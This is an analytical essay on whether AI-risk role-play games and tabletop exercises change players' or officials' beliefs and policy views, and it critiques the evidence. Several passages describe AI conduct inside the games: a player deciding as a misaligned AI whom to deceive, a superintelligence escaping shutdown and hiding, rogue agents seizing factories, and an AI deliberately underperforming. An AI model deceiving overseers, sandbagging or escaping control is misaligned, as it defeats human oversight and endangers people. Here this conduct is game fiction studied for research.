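That study has been forthcoming for some time. CSER states that the team evaluates its exercises through participant surveys before and after play, observation during the game, and facilitator assessments. It says academic publications using these will appear "shortly". If each participant's answers before and after play were matched, the survey results would be much better evidence than the facilitators' impressions.

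In June 2024, the trustees of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, wrote in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that they had yet to formally publish what they had learned from impact evaluations going back to 2019. They listed a paper in preparation on how well the game communicates global catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behavior. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still promised the results "in due course" in a paper published in February 2025.

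As of December 2026, searches turn up no published version of the promised study and no survey results elsewhere. The project has not closed. The charity's entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, shows an income of £306,497 for the year to April 2025 and lists running the game as the charity's main activity.

The surveys may have found an effect despite the delay, since academic papers often take years and researchers may put one aside for reasons unrelated to its results. But studies that find no effect are more likely to go unpublished, so the promise of a study shouldn't count as evidence that the game changes minds. Until the results appear, nobody outside the team can know whether the surveys asked about the probability of catastrophe, how many players answered, or whether the team matched their answers.

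The data probably have gaps. The facilitators completed their own form for only 40 percent of games, even though they had designed the project and had an interest in documenting it. Technology Strategy Roleplay reported that about 150 people had played between November 2022 and the spring of 2024, but its trustees calculated this figure by multiplying 19 recorded games by an assumed average of eight players. Without an actual count of players, a survey can't have a meaningful response rate. An incomplete survey would still be worth publishing if it included the number of players missing from it.

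Lara Mani, a CSER researcher who contributed to the design of the online version of Intelligence Rising, looks for evidence on which ways of communicating global catastrophic risks work with policymakers, industry and the public, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The profile also mentions that she uses role-playing games to raise awareness of AI safety. The charity's trustees also planned to bring in outside experts to set up an evaluation process and publish the findings in peer-reviewed journals. An evaluation by an outside team could be more convincing than one by people who helped make the game, particularly if the team chose the questions and announced them before seeing any answers.

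### What players have said

Without the surveys, there is very little evidence in the players' own words. After more than 30 early games, Avin and colleagues reported that players appeared highly satisfied, that most were interested in playing again, and that many wanted to read more about the organizations, roles and strategies they had encountered. The paper doesn't include the number of players who gave feedback or the questions they answered.

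These are reactions to the game, and people can enjoy a game without changing their minds. An interest in reading more is the most informative reaction, because it could lead to a change of belief later. The team could have checked it by asking players a month afterwards what they had read. Avin and colleagues also concluded from the feedback that players found the game's main themes salient, including competition between powerful actors and decisions made under time pressure. Since the designers built the game around those themes, this shows that players noticed the intended themes.

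Press coverage adds little. Axios interviewed Gruetzemacher, the game's designer, but quoted no players. He said he would like to run the game for members of the Trump administration, to help them realize that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination on algorithms. The article includes no evidence that any player has adopted this policy preference.

The most revealing accounts come from players of one online game that Gruetzemacher ran. The American team had spent six years of game time building an agreement under which China, the United States, Alphabet and Tencent would stop most research on making AI more powerful. When China came close to winning through its cyber power, one of the two American players agreed to overlook a breach so that Alphabet could research cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. The American team had already used both of its actions, and the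 player could not think of a response in the two minutes left in the turn. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China ended up in control of the world.

This player wrote afterwards that the episode had given them, for the first time, a gut-level appreciation of the kind of mistake that could destroy humanity. The account is a retrospective self-report of feeling a danger more keenly. It is more convincing than a tick next to "much more concerned", because the player identified the exact moment responsible and described a new idea about how a disaster might happen. In that idea, a few minutes of confusion could cause a disaster after years of careful diplomacy. The player did not give a probability of catastrophe from before or after the game, so we cannot tell whether their risk estimate changed.

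The same player raised doubts about what the game had taught. They had switched between acting as a real administration might and acting as an altruist who had somehow got into government. They had realized that it would be better for another team to win than for everyone to lose, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. They thought the rules encouraged recklessness because either one team won or everyone lost, and they wanted a version in which the teams could win together. If they were right, their fear was partly a response to a rule that may not hold in the real world.

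Other players of that game drew different lessons. The player who represented China concluded that leaders who hide their intentions and build power covertly can beat leaders who are open about their good intentions. This is a general belief about politics, but experience with the rules could explain the victory as well as deception does, since the player had played before and admitted that this was a little unfair to the others. The player who ran Alphabet mostly regretted having pursued AGI in public instead of in secret, which is a lesson about how to play the game better. All three players had the same facilitator and saw the same ending, and an organizer who asked them only whether the game had changed their thinking might have recorded three identical answers.

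### How the facilitators changed their own minds

The facilitators gave the most detailed reports of changed beliefs. Each had run 15 to 20 games, so they had much more exposure than almost any player. The third of their agreed questions was about their own views, so they also reflected on those more systematically than on players' beliefs.

The facilitators have become significantly more concerned about an AI race, especially one that leads to war. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop its rival from completing radically transformative AI, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to see why a government might attack. If it believes that a rival's AI will give the rival permanent dominance, and no treaty protects its independence, it may regard an attack as self-defense. They now consider such a war a catastrophic risk in itself, even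 if the AI would have been safe.

Over the years they also became "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning' an AI race", particularly if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They note that they live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values. They argue that the West would be far better off losing the race but keeping its autonomy and values than suffering a global catastrophe. They also cite the games, in which players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American government did, and a Chinese victory often came with risks reduced as far as possible.

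The comparison of outcomes doesn't depend on evidence from the games. The observation about China's behavior is much weaker support, because mostly Europeans and Americans played China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that it isn't clear whether confident players portrayed their roles accurately. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The facilitators therefore saw how students and AI researchers in places like Oxford imagine Beijing would act. If this made the facilitators more relaxed about a Chinese victory, they were relying on their players' guesses.

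The facilitators also changed their views on what governments should do. They came to see a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical in any future where one AI system dominates, but realized it would be hard to enforce, since the winner could break its promise once it had the technology. They became more convinced that countries and companies need to coordinate on safety research, even if some contribute nothing and benefit from others' work. They also concluded that people who see only public information probably have a flawed picture of AI development, and that rules requiring companies to be transparent, at least with government officials, could be crucial.

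Watching players respond to the incentives of their roles convinced the facilitators that informing or lobbying people is not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI. They now think it crucial to change the incentives themselves. If they are right, an educational game could make a minister much more worried about AI without much changing what the minister does in office.

The facilitators move between optimism and pessimism about whether AI will turn out well, and some are more pessimistic than others. They write that running the games made this uncertainty feel more visceral. But they have very high confidence that the world will be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years. They don't give a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, either as they see it now or as they saw it when they began.

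The facilitators reported these changes in retrospect and over several years, so the changes are harder to attribute to the game than a change over one afternoon would be. The facilitators were working on AI throughout those years, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and they acknowledge that their sense of how fast AI is moving may come from their other research as well as from the games. The games more plausibly changed their views on war and China, because they can describe the events in play that persuaded them. Their report that they became more accepting of a Chinese victory is also more credible because, as researchers committed to Western values, they had little to gain by announcing it.

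Other people can easily make these personal changes sound like findings when they repeat them. Under the heading "What they found", Axios listed military attacks by governments that had fallen behind, and noted that the developers had become more concerned about such attacks. The attacks happened in the games and the rising concern was the opinion of three designers, but a reader could take both as results of the research.

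## What players of the AI 2027 exercise and similar games say changed

Players of other games have published their own accounts, some under their real names. If a named player wrote about AI before the game, readers can compare the player's earlier views with the change the player reports.

### Playing the rogue AI

Adler, who played the misaligned AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, makes the boldest claim. He published his account on June 24, 2025, as *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A facilitator from the project ran the session, and the players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Two played the US president and chief of staff, and another represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which Adler's character grew more capable, including at training even more powerful AI.

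Adler was worried about AI long before he wrote this. He had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety research, and announced his departure in January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that he called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble". OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* gives his reasons in a longer quotation: no lab had solved alignment, the problem of keeping an AI working toward human goals, and faster racing made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time.

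The exercise dramatizes the same worries about a race, an AI with the wrong goals, and very little time. Adler can't have learned them from the game, since he had stated them publicly five months before his account appeared. He also writes as someone who already agreed with the game's designers that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The dice that set his character's values illustrated this opinion well, because they made alignment a matter of luck. But the designers chose to use dice, so the roll gave him no new evidence for it.

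The game could more plausibly have shown Adler the problem from the AI's side. He writes that the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. The player has to decide whom to deceive and when to act, and someone who has worried about misalignment for years may never have had to make those decisions. This would change how he thinks about the risk, as his title puts it, even if he thought a catastrophe just as likely as before. We can't tell from his January statement whether his risk estimate changed, because "very risky gamble" isn't a number.

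Feedback from other players would help show whether Adler's experience was typical. The AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for groups and invites them to run it themselves, so it has had chances to collect feedback. As of December 2026, searches turn up no participant survey or feedback figures from the project.

### A good ending, by luck

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, played an early version of the exercise at The Curve, a conference, in November 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who launched *AI 2027* the following year, had set this version in 2026. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *AI #92* that he represented OpenAI and tried to act as its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. He then lost a die roll that decided a power struggle over a merged American AI project, and played the rest of the game as Elon Musk.

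Humanity did well in this game, which Mowshowitz credits to another die roll that made the AIs' values almost perfectly good. He thinks AIs in such a scenario are far more likely to be misaligned, and that the game would then have ended badly one way or another. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but he judged it too loose to work. He was right not to take comfort from a lucky roll, and a disaster that follows from an unlucky one deserves the same skepticism, though a player who already expects disaster may be less inclined to question it.

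He did become more convinced of one thing he already expected, that people would at some point decide to trust the AIs and accept that everyone is doomed if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. After the game he called this outcome "an even stronger attractor than I realized". He reasons that the AIs only have to seem helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone, because a company or government that refuses to hand decisions over to them expects to lose to one that agrees, unless everyone refuses together.

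This is the most useful of the players' accounts because Mowshowitz names a specific belief, says which way it moved and explains why. However, it is a retrospective self-report, and he doesn't say how much stronger the belief became. It also strengthened in response to decisions that players made in role. He paid limited attention to alignment because he thought Altman would do the same, and when his team tried to take its concerns to the president, the player in that role was distracted by geopolitics. He called this "fun realism", but these decisions reflect how people at an AI conference imagine powerful people behave.

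His two other main takeaways are closer to lessons in strategy. One is that players must avoid throwing away games they would win by default, as well as try to rescue losing positions. The other is that how the game went depended heavily on assumptions about technology, especially about when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive. He didn't need the game to convince him that AI could become that persuasive, since elsewhere in the same newsletter he argues for it on other grounds and calls the opposing view "sufficiently absurd" that he hardly knows where to start.

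The rest of the weekend may also have influenced him. He attended a question session on the theme "everyone dies" and argued about AI with people who disagreed with him. He also had some connection to the project, since he reviewed the *AI 2027* scenario's website before publication and offered minor notes (Mowshowitz, 2025).

### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post by another player in the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise based on *AI 2027* that took place in Washington about a year earlier. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. When the AI unmistakably went rogue, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers.

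At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmaneuver everyone else, whether by hacking, social engineering or some method they hadn't thought of. They were judging the situation in the game, and the writer doesn't say what any of them had believed beforehand. Some of the officials may have arrived confident that governments could shut such an AI down, but the game wouldn't have changed the views of any who had already spent years arguing that governments couldn't.

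The writer notes that the players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight the rogue one. A player could conclude from this ending that governments need powerful AIs for defense, or that nobody should build such systems until people understand them. The writer leans toward restraint.

### Animal advocates in Warsaw

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a three-hour, four-round game about AGI and animal welfare. Sentient Futures had adapted it from the AI Futures Project's exercise. The organizers chose people who might influence the movement's direction and gave them roles that suited their expertise, such as governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and advocates.

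The scenario opened in January 2029, when China introduced AI-run farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against the farms in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and easy to get, and few consumers cared. At a major AI company, vegan employees went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike succeeded for a while, but after the second round the game's organizers announced that American labs had developed AGI. AGI made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. By the final turn, the United States and China were close to a world war, and governments cared much more about food supplies than about animals.

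Afterwards, the organizers asked the players for candid reflections and published a selection, partly in paraphrase. One player said that normal campaigning methods had lost all their power and hadn't had time to work, and that the game had updated their thinking about a "rapidly closing window of opportunity" for advocates to shape what happens to animals. Another thought the movement should concentrate on what will work in the next five years instead of what worked in the past ten. A third called the animal organizations "woefully underprepared", and someone said the game had made them sad. One player saw room to cooperate with farm-technology companies on reducing suffering, but found it deeply unsatisfying to rely on that alone.

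These comments are about strategy and urgency, and none includes a risk estimate. The remark about the closing window comes closest to a timeline, but it has no date. The player might have meant that AGI is coming soon, or that animal advocates will lose their influence whenever it comes. It is also unclear whether the player already held this view and became more certain of it, or first adopted it that day.

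The game's schedule may explain some of the urgency. A campaign that needs years to change public opinion has little chance when AGI arrives halfway through a four-round game. One player found it striking that two versions of the animal game both ended with the United States and China in conflict and animal welfare pushed aside. But the same organizers adapted both versions from the same exercise, so the second ending is weaker confirmation than a similar ending in an unrelated game would be. The organizers warn that the results aren't a prediction and were only as good as the players' ability to think like their characters.

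Even so, a change of strategy among 19 leaders could matter more to animals than a change in their risk estimates. It would also be easier to verify, because the organizers could ask each leader a year later which plans or budgets had changed and whether they would have changed anyway.

### Two megagames

A megagame puts several teams in one room, with dozens of players negotiating at the same time. About 40 people in Berkeley played a preview of *The Endgame*, D. Scott Phoenix's live role-play. They represented AI companies, investors, the Chinese government, the public and the AI itself over three rounds, which took about an hour and a half. The United States and China went to war early on. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted some kind of coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended.

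One player, a game designer new to AI safety, wrote that many educated people don't fully understand how severe the problem is, and that they had been one of those people "a month ago". This player seems to have started with the least knowledge of anyone in these accounts, so the change may have been large. But it took place over about a month, and the designer doesn't attribute it to the game. The worry may have come first, since someone who has just become worried about AI is more likely to attend a game about it.

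The designer did say that the game led to an idea for a better one, with proper rules for money, computing power and other resources. The designer also came to think that playing such a game could teach the public in a way that gloomy posts on an internet forum don't. This is an opinion about other people's beliefs, and the designer hopes to build such a game for the public.

Players at the preview were also confused about what "the AI" was supposed to be. It could have been a superintelligence with its own goals, or malicious people using a powerful AI after disabling its safeguards. A player who left more worried could have been worried about either.

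The second megagame was about AI ethics more than catastrophe. *Age of Intelligence*, a blog post from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), describes a session on December 3, 2024, with 30 students, faculty and staff. Five teams representing major powers and technology companies played nine rounds in three hours, along with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. They had to decide, for instance, whether to share safety methods with a competitor to prevent a catastrophe. When a cyberattack grounded all air traffic in the game, teams could no longer send representatives across the room.

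Interviewed players kept using the word "chaos", not always as a complaint. One suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to pursue. This player may have learned something about themselves, or about companies, by noticing how they had behaved in the game. That could well be a deeper lesson than a new opinion about AI, but the player didn't report a new opinion. HvA also writes that the role-play helped players understand opposing viewpoints, but it includes no player's description of one. The team promised another post about how players' understanding of AI ethics had changed. Searches turned up no such post, so this is the second game, after Intelligence Rising, whose promised results are missing.

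### Looking for players who left unmoved

Searches turn up no player who says that a game about advanced AI made them less worried or left their opinions exactly as they were, though there are hints of both. Mowshowitz had heard that Kokotajlo's game was "rather hopeful in key ways" the one time people with something like a national security background played it. This secondhand report seems to describe how the session went, not what the players thought afterwards.

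Some players doubted what they had seen in the games. One had seen the humans win easily in one scenario and the AIs win easily in another, and wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. Another had played both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures exercise that ran for more than six hours, and guessed that they had learned about as much from each. But this player wished they could trust the games to model creative strategies accurately, because so much depended on quick rulings by a busy facilitator. Both players enjoyed the exercise despite their doubts, and neither said they had become less worried about AI itself.

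Unmoved players are hard to find, which isn't surprising, because someone who leaves a game with the same opinions has little to write about. The stories people retell tend to be dramatic or funny, and such stories are worth telling whether or not they changed anyone's mind. In one session, the Western AI kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, and the horrified Western players assumed it was misaligned. They learned after the game that it had been aligned all along and had wanted a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

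### What volunteered accounts can establish

Three of the six accounts credit a game with changing someone's view. In a fourth, a player's view changed over a month that included a game. The other two don't say whether anyone's view of AI changed. No player reports becoming less worried.

| Account | Change reported | Evidence of the earlier view |
|---|---|---|
| Adler, AI Futures Project's exercise | How he thinks about AI risk | Public statement five months before his account |
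| Mowshowitz, early version of the exercise | Trusting the AIs is harder to avoid than he had realized | His own recollection |
| One player in Warsaw | Time to influence the future for animals is running out | None |
| Game designer, *The Endgame* | Understands the severity of the AI safety problem, over a month | The designer's own recollection |
| Player in Washington | None stated | None |
| Interviewed players, HvA | None stated about AI | None |

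These accounts are good evidence that a game can change what someone thinks about AI. A single honest and reasonably self-aware player would be enough to establish that, and Mowshowitz is easier to believe because he explains why he changed his mind. The accounts could also help organizers decide what to ask in a survey. An organizer who had read them might add a question on whether leaders would hand control to AIs that seemed trustworthy, which a standard question about the probability of extinction does not cover.

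Published accounts can't show how often players change their minds, because players decide whether to write and organizers decide which remarks to publish. Suppose that 1,000 people have played and the game changed the views of 50 of them. If one in ten of those 50 writes about it, and about one in a thousand of the other 950 does, there will be five accounts of change and one of no change. Now suppose that the game changed the views of 500 players. If one in a hundred of them writes about it, and one in 500 of the others does, the result is the same. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same published record could come from a game that changed the views of 5 percent of its players or of half of them.

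If 60 players had written accounts instead of six, readers would know more about the ways people can change, but they would still need to know how many players wrote nothing and what those players thought.

The size of the changes is just as uncertain. "An even stronger attractor than I realized" could describe a rise in confidence from 60 to 65 percent or from 60 to 95 percent. The people who write about a game are also likely to be the ones it affected most, so even exact figures from them would probably overstate its effect on an ordinary player.

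## What exercises with officials show about policy preferences

Few officials publish their own accounts of AI futures games, but RAND publishes after-action reports on its Day After AGI series, in which many players have worked in government. The 52 runs that Girven had counted by October 2025 totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 attendances at two hours a run. The format was in use long before games about AGI, and RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier "Day After" exercise for senior national security figures, intended to help build a national consensus on strategy.

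The reports on AGI include a lot of advice to presidents and ministers, on subjects from energy regulation to electromagnetic weapons. Players gave this advice while playing roles, so it doesn't show what they would want a real government to do, let alone whether the game changed what they wanted.

### Racing China or reaching an understanding

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the exercise. If each run had the usual 10 to 16 players, there were 60 to 96 in total. The first turn introduces China's $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and in the second an American company claims to have reached AGI already.

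Players first had to decide whether to believe these technical claims, and they debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players' advice on China depended on what they thought AGI would do for the country that got it first. Players who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an entente, an understanding between rivals. Advice also depended on how much time players thought the government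 had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI.

This finding shows that a policy preference can depend on a prediction. Two players who both want the United States to remain secure may disagree about racing China if one thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others for decades, and the other thinks the chance is 20 percent. If a game raised the second player's estimate to 80 percent, that player might start to favor a race without caring any less about safety.

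However, the finding compares players with one another and doesn't follow any player over time. Someone who recommended a race may have believed in a first-mover advantage for years. Players who already wanted to compete with China may also have found the first-mover argument convincing because it supported their position. The published summary groups the recommendations by players' beliefs, not by turn, so it doesn't show whether anyone who wanted to race in the first turn preferred an entente by the second.

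An organizer could use the finding to write a better survey. Before and after the game, players could say whether they support a specific agreement with China and answer a question such as "If China builds AGI one year before the United States, what is the probability that China will have a decisive military advantage ten years later?", with AGI defined on the form. The organizer could then see whether players who changed their minds about the agreement also changed their predictions.

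### When new facts change the advice

Players' views shift most clearly between turns in the Robot Insurgency scenario, where an unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players. Smith and colleagues attribute most opinions to "participants", so readers usually can't tell whether an opinion came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst.

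In the first turn, players wanted very different responses to the attack depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They noted that the government could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

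Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive and preventive action.

In the second turn, players knew that AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories. Players in all four runs then considered it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. They thought it would help to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

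The players went from contemplating war with China to seeking its help in one week of game time, but they may have changed their advice only because the facts had changed. In the first turn, they had already said that a rogue AI would be a reason to cooperate with China. In the second turn, the expert who briefed them identified the attacker as a rogue AI, so they could have been following the same rule throughout.

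Suppose a player gives each of two policies a score for how well it would turn out.

| Policy | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to confront China | +10 | −10 |
| Cooperate with China | −5 | +10 |

In the first turn, the player thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China attacked and a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI did. The expected score for confrontation is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and for cooperation it is −0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = −0.5, so the player recommends confrontation. In the second turn, the player is certain that a rogue AI attacked, so confrontation scores −10 and cooperation scores 10. The player now recommends cooperation, although the four numbers in the table have not changed.

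A change in policy preference would be a change in those four numbers. A player might come to think that cooperation would fail even against a rogue AI, because China would use the cooperation to learn about American weaknesses. The scenario could also have made a real attack by a rogue AI seem more likely to the player. The recommendation in the second turn is not evidence of either change, since the player had to accept the rogue AI as a fact of the game. RAND's designers had emphasized loss of control because people often describe it as a very large risk even though it is unclear how it would happen.

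The same problem affects the newest report in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. The games themselves depict advanced AI causing profound economic disruption, so these warnings show that players took the premise seriously. We can't tell from them how likely players consider mass unemployment, or whether they considered it less likely before the game.

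### When the role limits the options

RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report 15 to 20 officials in each session. The total of 45 to 60 is about three times as many as in the four Robot Insurgency runs.

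The officials played members of a national cabinet. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the first turn, the cabinet had some leverage over the developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download and run it, so the cabinet lost that leverage.

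The officials debated when cyberattacks become a national crisis, and whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. They also had to decide how to treat the company. Acting against it would mean admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic harm of moving against a national asset. Two players who hesitated could have argued for the same thing in the session for different reasons. One may personally favor strict rules for AI companies, but have thought that a minister who had just funded one would hesitate. The other may sincerely believe that Europe needs its own AI companies.

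The American exercises ask for only light role-play, so players have more freedom to speak for themselves, but the National Security Advisor still wants a recommendation for the president, and the players' fictional staffs supply courses of action. A player who thinks governments should have banned the most powerful AI systems years ago can't choose that option after uncontrolled agents have spread around the world. The player can raise it if the group discusses what might have prevented the crisis, but RAND includes that discussion in only some runs. In the crisis, players choose what they consider the best remaining option, which can be far from what they would want today.

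The European officials' priorities for crisis preparation are closer to personal opinions, because they concern what real governments should do in advance. The officials wanted governments to agree on thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because without thresholds they had spent time in the game debating what they were facing. They also wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefenses, independent experts who can evaluate AI risks, and a regular flow of information from developers to government. For the crisis itself, they wanted specific, practical messages for the people and organizations most exposed, and international arrangements that can start working quickly, because negotiations in the game had been too slow.

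These are plausible policy preferences, and the people who hold them could act on them. But the published summary doesn't show how many officials supported each priority, or which priorities they already held when they arrived. For example, someone who works on cybersecurity in Berlin or Paris may have been asking for a review of cyberdefenses for years.

### No record of what players wanted before

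To show that an exercise changed policy preferences, RAND would need to know what players wanted before it began. Smith and colleagues rely on the notetakers' record of the discussion, and their full account of the method describes no entry poll, exit poll or feedback form. RAND's published summaries of the Two Moonshots and European exercises don't mention a poll either, though RAND may have unpublished feedback.

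At the end, players look back at their first responses. This is the closest the format comes to comparing earlier and later views, but both views are responses to the game's scenario. A player who says "we should have called Beijing sooner" is judging a move by what happened later in the scenario. Smith and colleagues don't report these answers separately.

The lack of a record of players' earlier views matters most when a recommendation is popular for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, a virus generated by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and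 early warning. That would also help against a natural pandemic, so players could have wanted it before the exercise because of COVID. They also debated whether AI is a game changer for biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. An exercise could easily change opinions on those questions, but detecting a change would require a record of players' opinions before play.

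RAND could collect that record in a few minutes. The facilitator could give players the same question before the briefing for Robot Insurgency and again after they leave their roles: "If an AI system that nobody controlled attacked American infrastructure, should the US government share technical intelligence about it with China within 24 hours?" Players would answer as themselves on a card, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because the question already identifies the attacker, learning its identity in the game wouldn't by itself change their answers. The facilitator could also ask how likely such an attack is by a given date, to separate a changed preference from a changed risk estimate. Officials might be reluctant to put opinions about China on paper, so each card should have an invented code instead of a name.

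The series is already large enough for such a survey to be informative. With an average of 13.5 players in each of the 52 runs and an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 3.5. The roughly 700 places would provide as much information as 200 independent people, which is about the number needed to detect an effect of d = 0.2. This assumes that every player answers one question common to all nine scenarios and that nobody plays twice. RAND has run hundreds of games, so it could have reached that sample size even with many missing answers. By comparison, Kestin and Soares obtained 89 matched sets of answers from a single public event at Harvard.

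RAND's omission is understandable, because the exercises were designed to find out what a government would need in a crisis. Smith and colleagues don't claim that anyone's preferences changed. It would be a mistake to cite the exercises as evidence that officials have come to favor cooperation with China, or that playing the game would persuade other officials to favor it.

Readers can also mistake the organizers' preferences for the players'. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging AI scenarios. It draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The recommendation may well reflect what participants said that day, but it is the authors' conclusion, and they call their findings preliminary. Only the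 participants' own answers would show how many of them agreed.

### Gaps that players notice

The reports can be valuable even if nobody's beliefs changed. Players trying to manage a crisis discover that they need something and don't know where to get it. The government can then often check whether it exists.

In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything, and doubted that the United States could do it. They also wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline before the AI reached it, but didn't know what to unplug first. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors because they had nothing better, but a list of whole sectors is little help in deciding which water plant to disconnect. Whether a more detailed list exists, and whether a president could get it within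 an hour, are questions of fact that don't depend on how likely the players think a rogue AI is.

An observation can be useful even if only one group makes it. In every run, players proposed large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government would first need a secure way to communicate. This may be the most important thing anybody noticed, because it reveals a flaw in the other groups' plans, even though a view raised by one group out of four would carry little weight in a survey of opinion.

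Disagreements can be just as informative. Two groups discussed what to tell the public after the rogue AI appeared. Some players thought the government might have to encourage civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others replied that people might destroy the equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need effective messages whichever policy it chose. An official writing those messages would learn from the disagreement that the government must settle the policy first.

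Players in several scenarios also wanted the government to be able to assess AI systems for itself. In Two Moonshots, they needed to know whether a company had really built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they needed to study an unfamiliar AI and trace its origin, and many noted that most AI talent works in the private sector. The European officials had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. RAND designed all three scenarios and left players short of technical information in each, which weakens this agreement as evidence. But people who have worked in the relevant agencies are well placed to say whether anyone there could really have supplied that information.

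The lists of what players wanted are a poor guide to how a government should spend its money. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks but describe no budget that would have forced players to choose among them. Without one, players can ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without giving up anything else. The analysts also included capabilities that the discussion only implied, so some items may reflect the analysts' views as much as the players'.

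At least one RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), combines observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. Its recommendations, which don't depend on any player having changed their mind, include that insurers, investors and major purchasers use safety criteria when choosing which AI developers to do business with. Interviews can add information that the players may not have. An insurer, for example, can say whether an idea from a game is practical.

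Smith and colleagues also propose running Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities added. For instance, players might be able to trace the cyberattack quickly. If RAND gave this ability to randomly chosen groups, it could test whether faster attribution leads to better decisions or only quicker ones. The results would be about decisions players make in their roles, but those are what this experiment is meant to measure.

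## How the game and its setting can shape the answers

A matched survey could show that players' estimates of AI risk rose during a game, but it wouldn't show why. The players may have learned something about AI. They may also have absorbed an assumption the designers put into the rules, reacted to a frightening ending, or given the answer the facilitator seemed to want.

### Assumptions in the rules

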